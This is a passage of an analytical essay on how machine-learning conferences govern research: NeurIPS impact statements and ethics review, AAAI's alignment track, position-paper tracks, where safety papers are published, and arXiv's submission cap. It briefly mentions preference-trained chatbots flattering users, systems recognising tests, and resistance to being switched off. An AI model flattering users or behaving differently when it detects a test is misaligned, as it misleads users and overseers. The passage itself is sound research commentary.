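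In a test that year, NeurIPS also had two separate committees review the same 882 papers. One committee flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers on average (23 × 22 / 882), so the committees agreed more often than chance would predict. Still, if the first committee flagged a paper, there was only a 13% chance that the second did too.

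The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. Of the papers that two of them read, both found an ethical issue in about 39%, neither did in about 35%, and they disagreed on the rest. Some technical reviewers flagged papers they simply didn't like. Others missed papers that used datasets withdrawn by their creators for ethical reasons, and the chairs found these late in the process by searching for the datasets' names. A keyword search treats every paper alike, and Samy Bengio and colleagues recommend doing it systematically.

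Reviewers in 2021 could choose from seven categories of concern, including discrimination, privacy and plagiarism. None was specifically about dangerous capabilities, though a paper on weapons would have fitted under the one for inappropriate applications. A reviewer worried that a general training method would make models better at deceiving people had no obvious category to choose.

The NeurIPS ethics review has kept growing. In 2023, reviewers flagged 502 papers, or 3.77% of submissions, and 396 people served as ethics reviewers (Chen, Mackey and Poland, 2023, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2023 Ethics Review Process*). Other conferences have had similar trouble running an ethics review. NAACL, a conference on language processing, sent 143 of its 1,797 main-track submissions to an ethics committee in 2021. Its chairs wrote in *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021) that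 the review was highly valuable but very difficult to do well, and that as much of it as possible should happen before submission.

### The checklist that replaced the statement

NeurIPS dropped the compulsory statement after one year. The 2021 chairs said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility, and introduced a checklist covering reproducibility, research ethics and social impact. One item was whether the authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. This discussion could go anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. NeurIPS allowed an extra page for it, though authors could use that page for another experiment instead.

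Liu and colleagues searched the 2021 papers for phrases such as "societal impact" and found a discussion in 768, or 32.9%. In 2020, about 90% of papers had included more than an opt-out. They also read 12 of the remaining 2021 papers to check for discussions the search had missed, and found none. That sample is small, but even if one in five of the remaining papers had contained a discussion, the total would have been under half.

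The drop is good evidence that the 2020 rule changed what authors wrote, because most stopped writing impact statements when they no longer had to. But a third of papers still had one, far more than the one in 100 that Birhane's team found. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Birhane's team read only highly cited papers and Liu's search also picked up statements that a project had no negative effects. Some authors probably kept the habit, with a reminder from the checklist.

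The discussions were often weak. Liu and colleagues read 231 of them closely. In 14%, authors attributed the danger to malicious users, and in 18% to people applying the method where it wasn't suitable. Authors proposed a way to reduce the harm in only 26 statements, and had carried one out in only five.

### The risks that Prunkl foresaw

Prunkl's team listed six ways the 2020 rule might go wrong, drawing partly on experience with research funders, who had long asked applicants about broader impacts. In one British funding round, nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their projects. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society.

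| Risk | Did it appear? |
|---|---|
| Poor statements | Yes. Many were short or one-sided |
| Trivial treatment of ethics | Probably, though two words may be enough for a paper on a theorem |
| Resentment among researchers | Yes, in some survey answers. How common it was is unclear |
| False sense of security | Unknown. These studies didn't test whether readers felt reassured |
| Unintended signals, such as that ethics is an afterthought | Partly. Some authors saw only a bureaucratic constraint |
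| A polarised field | Not clearly. Opinion on the framing was divided, but in much the same way in universities and companies |

Ashurst, who also worked on Prunkl's paper, found evidence in the statements for only the first two. The others concern attitudes, which can't be judged from a statement's text. Prunkl and colleagues had also hoped the statements would alert policymakers to problems sooner, but none of these studies tested that.

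### Has anyone done different research?

Ethics review has changed some papers. Authors have removed datasets, and ethics reviewers have recommended further experiments or limits on who can get the code. Projects dropped or redesigned because of the rules on impact statements and ethics review are much harder to find.

Timing is one reason to expect impact statements to change few projects. By the time authors submit a paper, they have chosen the question, collected the data and run the experiments. University boards that protect human subjects review a study before it starts. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, argue that researchers should also reflect on social effects at the start, before they settle on data and methods. A conference rule can prompt this early reflection only indirectly, if authors remember their last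 statement when they plan their next project.

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) follows flagged papers across resubmissions. Such a study can show how a paper changes after a flag, but not what its authors would have worked on without one.

A randomised trial could show whether impact statements change research. A commenter on a blog post by Jessica Hullman, who worked on the studies led by Nanayakkara and Liu, suggested excusing half of NeurIPS papers from the statement and comparing the papers' effects a year later. But the research in those papers would already be finished, so the trial should follow researchers instead. NeurIPS could randomly choose half of a large set of research groups and require statements from them for three years while excusing the rest. It would have to assign whole groups rather than individuals, because colleagues talk to one another.

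Assessors would then examine everything the groups produced, including papers they sent elsewhere. They would look for problems defined in advance, such as using a withdrawn dataset or releasing an impersonation tool without safeguards. Someone would first have to remove the impact statements so that the assessors couldn't tell which groups had written them.

The number of projects needed in each half, for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

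$$n=\frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where *p*<sub>1</sub> is the share of projects with such a problem in the excused groups and *p*<sub>2</sub> is the share in the others. If the rule cut problems from 5% of projects to 2.5%, about 900 projects in each half would be enough. If it cut them only to 4%, the trial would need about 6,700 in each half, and more in practice because projects from the same group resemble one another. NeurIPS had about 13,300 submissions in 2023. It could therefore detect a large effect fairly easily, but might need several years of papers to detect a small one.

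Conferences already run similar trials. According to NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026), the chairs measure the quality of reviewing with randomised experiments, each approved by an independent board. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment ICML ran in 2026 on reviewers' use of language models. Excusing some groups from writing an impact statement for three years would take longer but would hardly be more dangerous.

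### The rules in 2026

ICML now has the stricter written rule. In 2023 it had only guidelines, but its 2026 call for papers requires an impact statement in a separate section outside the page limit. ICML also supplies a sentence that authors can copy, stating that the work may have many social consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". It warns that use of this sentence will be apparent if someone later flags the paper for ethics review.

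ICML's *Research Ethics* also says authors needn't comprehensively cover the speculative risks of general-purpose methods. That is fair to someone who has invented a faster optimizer and can't foresee every use of it, but it also excuses authors from discussing the risks of some of the work that matters most to safety. For example, training on human preferences was a general method, and few people in 2017 would have guessed that it would make chatbots flatter their users.

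NeurIPS still has its checklist and doesn't require a separate section. Authors can answer that they haven't discussed the harms, and a "No" with an explanation is more useful to a reader than a paragraph of filler. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a statistics paper, answered "No" and explained that it briefly described the benefits but did not address any negative effects.

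In May, the *Call for Ethics Reviewers* (NeurIPS, 2026) asked volunteers to review up to five papers each, mostly in two weeks of July. The ethics reviewers advise the main committee, which decides whether to accept a paper and rejects papers on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation.

The newest requirement applies to authors who submit datasets to NeurIPS's Evaluations and Datasets Track. They already had to supply a Croissant file, which describes the dataset in a standard machine-readable format. Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) announced in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* that the file must now include responsible-AI metadata. Authors have to describe the dataset's limitations and biases, any personal information in it, its likely social effects, and how they collected and labelled it. They also have to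 list the uses for which they have evidence that the data measures what they say it does. Omitting the metadata may be grounds for rejection, according to NeurIPS's hosting guidelines.

This is a better design than the 2020 statement. The questions are about a dataset the authors know well, and the answers stay with it, so an engineer who downloads it three years later can see, for example, that it contains few older patients. NeurIPS also provides software that checks whether the file is complete. But the software can't check whether the answers are true, and a reviewer with five papers to read may not find out either.

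### Boilerplate or a norm?

One of Abuhamad and Rheault's respondents predicted in 2020 that impact statements would become "pro forma with time", because authors could borrow from earlier papers. ICML has since provided a standard statement that authors can use. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) found that AI music researchers often wrote no statement, or wrote one that didn't engage with the ethics of their work. It argues that long checklists teach researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) found that authors at a 2025 language-processing conference followed the checklist's ethical and societal items less than its other items.

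Copying also happens with other compulsory statements. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) reports that 95 submissions to ICLR contained an identical paragraph about how their authors had used AI. These were under 1% of the disclosures in the study, so most authors at least changed the wording.

In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, Hullman (2024) thinks authors lack the training and incentive to criticise their own work. She proposes that they cite existing research on the harms of similar methods in the related work section. An advantage is that reviewers already know how to complain about missing references. The same commenter who proposed the trial objected that authors would cite any critical paper they could find before the deadline, and that a few poor papers would collect thousands of citations. Both the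 advantage and the objection are plausible, and a conference could try the idea on some of its papers before requiring it for all of them.

The case for a norm is that newcomers learn from even a weak rule what their field expects of them. *Atomist or Holist?* (2022) calls impact statements a positive step towards acknowledging the social responsibility of people who build and study AI. It also notes that other venues were following NeurIPS. In 2022 CVPR, the main computer vision conference, strongly encouraged authors to discuss the social consequences of their work. A doctoral student starting in 2026 has never known a time when the leading conferences didn't raise the subject. Such a norm could matter even if most statements are dull, just as safety inspections are useful even though most find nothing.

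Conference organisers have clearly adopted the norm of discussing a paper's impact. The evidence is mixed for authors, since most dropped the discussion as soon as it became optional, but many more kept it than had written one before.

In 2020, a commenter on the forum LessWrong discussing the NeurIPS call for papers hoped its impact statement requirement would gradually make safety work "more accepted as valuable". Safety work did become more accepted, but the timing doesn't suggest that the requirement was the cause. Safety's share of conference papers was still small in 2023, two years after NeurIPS dropped the requirement, and rose steeply only once chatbots were widely available for researchers to study.

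## How do tracks and separate venues shape attention to safety?

Impact statements are a demand on every author. Conference organisers can also encourage safety research more directly, by making it easier to publish.

Conference organizers can encourage safety work by listing it among the topics in the call for papers, so that authors know it is welcome. They can also recruit reviewers who know the subject, because a paper on an unfamiliar subject does better with such reviewers. They can set up a special track with its own reviewers and criteria, or give awards, though safety awards have mostly gone to papers with a clear experiment or a proof. They also decide whether a paper appears in the published proceedings, which has a large effect on whether it helps its author get a job.

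Recruiting the right reviewers is hardest for small subjects. If 6% of a conference's reviewers knew safety research and the organisers assigned three reviewers to each paper at random, only 17% of papers would get at least one who did. Real conferences match reviewers to papers by subject, so a paper on jailbreaks has a much better chance of getting one. But the three leading machine-learning conferences have published only nine papers on control in eight years, so they have few experts to review new work on it.

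### AAAI's alignment track

AAAI, which runs one of the largest AI conferences, held its first special track on alignment in 2025. The *Call for the Special Track on AI Alignment* lists eight topics: value alignment, scalable oversight and control, robustness and security, interpretability, governance, superintelligence, evaluation, and participation (how people affected by AI can help choose its values). The organisers wanted researchers to see these as fundamental questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". Two of the five chairs worked at Anthropic, and another was Yoshua Bengio.

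Reviewers for AAAI's alignment track judged each paper's relevance to alignment, its use of earlier alignment research, its novelty and the quality of its evaluation. The criterion on earlier research is the best argument for a separate track, because a reviewer who has never read about scalable oversight can't tell whether a paper repeats old work. But authors had to choose a track before submitting, and AAAI wouldn't move papers between tracks.

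AAAI (2025) kept the same topics and criteria for the 2026 conference. For the 2027 conference, AAAI (2026) replaced the topic of superintelligence with recursive self-improvement and automated AI research, and added topics on human–AI interaction and on groups of AI systems acting together. The list of keywords for submissions grew from 12 to 22 and now includes control, prompt injection, auditing and sycophancy. A new criterion rewards careful measurements, datasets and tools that other researchers can use.

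The 2027 call also includes questions that the break-ins of 2026 made urgent, such as who should oversee systems that developers use internally, and what a test measures if the system recognises it as a test. The call dates from July 2026, so the organisers probably wrote it before most of the break-ins became public. AAAI planned to notify authors of its decisions on November 30 and will hold the conference in February.

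### How well the papers fit

The 2025 volume from AAAI (2025) contains 66 papers from the conference's alignment track. The computer science bibliography dblp lists 106 for 2026 (*40th AAAI 2026*, 2026), an increase of 61%. The track is still a small part of the conference, which accepted 3,182 main-track papers in 2025 by Silva's count.

Judging by their titles, somewhat more than half of the 2025 papers and about two thirds of the 2026 papers are about aligning, attacking or understanding highly capable models. One from 2025 studies when an AI system would let a person switch it off. Two from 2026 cover scalable oversight, including how confirmation bias affects it. Many of the other papers, such as those on mathematical checks on ordinary neural networks, would count as safety only under the broad definition.

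A few papers are hard to place under any definition. The 2025 track included one on classroom questions that teachers wrote with AI's help, and the 2026 track had papers on diagnosing melanoma, grading language models' Chinese essays and measuring how realistic 3D shapes look. The track's name may be partly responsible, because "alignment" has other technical meanings, and the paper on 3D shapes has the word in its title. Silva sorted papers with a language model instead of by keyword partly because the word can also mean lining up two images.

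The number of papers in the track therefore overstates how much attention AAAI gives to alignment. But the track has published work that might be hard to publish elsewhere. In 2026 it accepted a paper by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim on how to design systems for reporting AI incidents, and one by Emmanouil Seferis and Timothy Fist on whether regulators could catch developers who split up a large computation to avoid scrutiny. Such papers may have no new algorithm or benchmark score, so an ordinary machine-learning reviewer might not know how to judge them. Their authors now have a peer-reviewed paper at a major conference to show a hiring committee.

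### NeurIPS and its position papers

NeurIPS has no safety track, and its calls for papers barely mention safety. *Call For Papers 2025* lists 12 topics and gives safety as one of six examples under "social and economic aspects". *Call For Papers 2026* has a longer list but doesn't mention safety or alignment. The closest topic is "Socio-technical aspects of AI".

The omission evidently hasn't kept safety papers out of NeurIPS, where their share has been similar to that at ICLR and ICML. Other topics are welcome under both NeurIPS lists, and an author can submit a jailbreak paper under language models. The omission is more likely to discourage someone whose work, such as a study of how companies respond to alerts, fits none of the listed topics.

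In 2025 NeurIPS added a track for position papers, which could suit some of this work. NeurIPS describes these papers as arguments about what should be done, rather than reports of completed research. When it launched the track, it announced that accepted papers would appear in the conference proceedings. The track helps safety researchers because a benchmark can't settle some of their questions, such as whether companies should let outside investigators see their records.

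NeurIPS (2026) reports that about 35% of reviewers were unresponsive in the track's first year. The organisers had to find emergency replacements, and decisions came so late that some rejected authors missed the deadlines of other conferences. Many people thought the track was biased against technical topics. The organisers say they rejected many papers that merely promoted the authors' own method, but concede that their reviewers may have been too similar in expertise.

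For 2026, the track's organizers planned to share a pool of reviewers with the other tracks and to put more weight on evidence and the quality of the argument. Late reviewers can also expect NeurIPS to withhold the reviews of their own papers, even papers in another track. These changes are sensible, and they show that a new track doesn't automatically come with good reviewers, which are supposed to be its main advantage.

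### Where safety papers appear

Some conferences specialise in the harms or weaknesses of AI. Besides FAccT, they include AIES, on AI, ethics and society, and SaTML, on secure and trustworthy machine learning. Roytburg and Miller counted how many papers at each venue from 2020 to 2025 were about safety or ethics:

| Venue | All papers | Safety or ethics papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAccT | 890 | 814 | 91% |
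| AIES | 583 | 535 | 92% |
| SaTML | 130 | 112 | 86% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,038 | 7% |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 779 | 6% |
| ICLR | 10,599 | 602 | 6% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 406 | 5% |
| Language-processing conferences | 52,604 | 2,156 | 4% |

The three specialised venues published under 2% of all these papers but 23% of those on safety or ethics. Most of those papers were on ethics. In Silva's sample, 97.1% of the 2,182 safety papers appeared at general machine-learning and language conferences, compared with 65.8% of ethics papers. The other 63 safety papers appeared at the three ethics venues Silva covered (FAccT, AIES and the smaller EAAMO).

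Safety papers are spread across venues almost exactly as papers in general are. They made up 3.7% of the papers at the ethics venues and 3.1% at the general conferences, which published 97.5% of all the papers in the sample. Silva concludes that safety research "barely enters" the ethics venues, but few safety papers appear there because those venues publish few papers of any kind. Ethics research is more unusual, since about a third of it appears at venues that publish only 2.5% of the papers.

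Silva left out SaTML, where security researchers might publish instead. Even if all 112 SaTML papers in the table were about safety, the general conferences' share of safety papers would fall only to about 92%.

Publishing at a general conference puts safety research in front of the people who build models, but they can easily miss it. A safety paper at NeurIPS in 2025 competed with more than 5,000 others, whereas at SaTML it would have competed with a few dozen, before an audience that had come to hear about security. Ethics researchers have also been moving towards the general conferences. The share of ethics papers published at ethics venues fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25.

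### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

People can attend the same conference for years without working together. To measure contact between safety and ethics researchers, Roytburg and Miller looked at who had written papers with whom. They scored each of the 6,442 papers on either subject by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the total number of safety and ethics terms it matched. A paper with only safety terms scored 1, and one with only ethics terms scored 0. About 9% of the papers scored in between.

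They then scored each author the same way and linked people who had written a paper together. They left out anyone with only one paper in the collection, which removed 78% of the 20,690 authors. In the remaining network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. If the camps were about equal in size and people chose their co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

Part of this gap comes from the method. Roytburg and Miller labelled authors by their papers, and co-authors share at least one paper. If two people write a safety paper together, neither can count as a pure ethics researcher. So a pure safety researcher and a pure ethics researcher can never appear as co-authors, however willing they are to collaborate. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks with randomly shuffled labels, but shuffling also removes the similarity that shared papers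 create, so the comparison can't correct for this problem. A fairer test would label each pair of authors using only the papers they didn't write together.

Their other measures show a smaller separation. Chains of up to five collaborations connected 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% in the shuffled networks. But such chains connected only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers were further from one another than from safety researchers. With chains of up to seven, the gap between the two camps was no longer statistically significant.

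Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between safety and ethics researchers depends on a few well-connected people. The top 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two groups. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 53%, which suggests that most of this dependence is a feature of the whole network.

In the network, 51% of authors had matched terms from both fields. Researchers clearly specialise, and each side's complaints about the other are real, but the two groups are less cut off from each other than the 83.1% figure suggests.

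Roytburg and Miller blame the divide partly on separate conferences. Silva's figures count against that explanation, because most papers in both fields appear at the same general conferences. Separate funding, university departments and interests are more likely causes.

### Separate tracks or shared ones?

Roytburg and Miller want conferences to create joint tracks that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. They address this proposal partly to IASEAI, a young conference meant to cover both safety and ethics. Its call for papers still tends to put the two in separate tracks.

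Requiring co-authors from both fields seems excessive, since authors could satisfy the rule by adding a name. Assigning reviewers from both fields would take little effort and could catch faults. For a new toxicity filter, a safety engineer would check how easily attackers can get around it, and a reviewer who studies language and race would check whether it wrongly flags African American English, as some earlier filters did.

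Reviewers who all come from one field may also share its blind spots. Alignment researchers might accept a weak assumption because everyone in their field makes it, while an outsider would object. And if engineers in other fields learn to skip the alignment sessions, alignment researchers will mostly be talking to people who already agree with them. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens. One way would be to compare how often papers outside safety cite AAAI's alignment papers and similar papers from its main track.

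A track inside a general conference is a reasonable compromise because it can have expert reviewers while its authors attend the same conference and publish in the same proceedings as everyone else. It makes most sense for subjects such as control, auditing and incident reporting, where qualified reviewers are scarce. Jailbreak research no longer needs this support. AAAI could also make choosing the wrong track less harmful by letting organisers move a paper in the first week, before reviewers have started on it.

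### Did tracks cause the growth in safety papers?

Safety's share of the papers in Silva's sample rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 1.5% to 4.0%. Nearly all the papers in the 2024 figure were submitted before the August 15, 2024 deadline for AAAI's first alignment track. The share also rose from 1.5% to 4.2% at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, which had no alignment track.

Before the alignment track, AAAI had tried to encourage safety work with a special track on safe, robust and responsible AI, whose abbreviation still appears in the 2025 alignment call. That earlier track may have attracted some safety papers to AAAI, but it can't explain why their share rose just as steeply at other conferences.

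Even in 2025, the alignment track was too small to affect the total much. Its 66 papers would make up only 5% of the 1,282 safety papers Silva counted that year, and some of the 66 weren't about safety. The organisers seem to have responded to a change that was already under way.

A track could still change which safety subjects people work on. AAAI's new keywords offer a way to find out. If papers on control and auditing become more common at AAAI in 2027 without becoming less common at other conferences, the track has probably encouraged new work. If they become less common elsewhere, the track may only have moved papers between conferences.

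### Workshops and online forums

Researchers propose workshop topics themselves, so a small field doesn't have to wait for a conference to recognise it. Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Call for Workshops*, describes workshops as an informal place for in-person discussion. A doctoral student can get criticism on an early experiment at one in December and submit a better version to NeurIPS's main track in May, if the workshop paper hasn't appeared in published proceedings.

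Online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum are faster still. A researcher can post a failed experiment, or an argument with no experiment, and get detailed objections the same day. But nobody has to review a post, and posting does little for an academic career. Someone who wants other machine-learning researchers to notice an idea usually has to turn it into a paper eventually.

### arXiv's limit on submissions

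Many researchers post their papers on arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, before a conference accepts them. Since October 1, 2026, each person may submit at most two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out how to handle papers written with AI tools. Monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators.

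Most safety researchers will never reach the submission limit. According to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026), the limit covers all subjects and counts rejected papers, but not papers that a co-author submits. On an astrophysics blog, telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting. A team of five could still post ten papers a month.

Independent researchers, of whom safety research has a fair number, have no such option. A paper that moderators reject still uses up half of their monthly allowance of two. Someone who finds a serious flaw in a popular model after posting two papers would have to wait until the next month or publish the warning elsewhere. This would do little harm, because a blog post or a private message to the developer is usually a quicker warning. The limit would mostly stop people from posting a new AI-written paper every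 few days, which would help readers looking for careful work.

It is too early to tell whether the limit is working. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 new papers in October, more than in September. But October has an extra day, and the number per day rose by less than 1%.

An earlier arXiv rule probably matters more to people who write about how companies should manage AI. The Decoder reports that arXiv now accepts computer science review articles and position papers only after peer review, although ordinary research on technology's social effects is exempt. Someone who wants to post a position paper arguing that AI companies should share incident reports therefore has to get it accepted by a journal or conference first, and a position-paper track like the one at NeurIPS is one of the few places to submit one.
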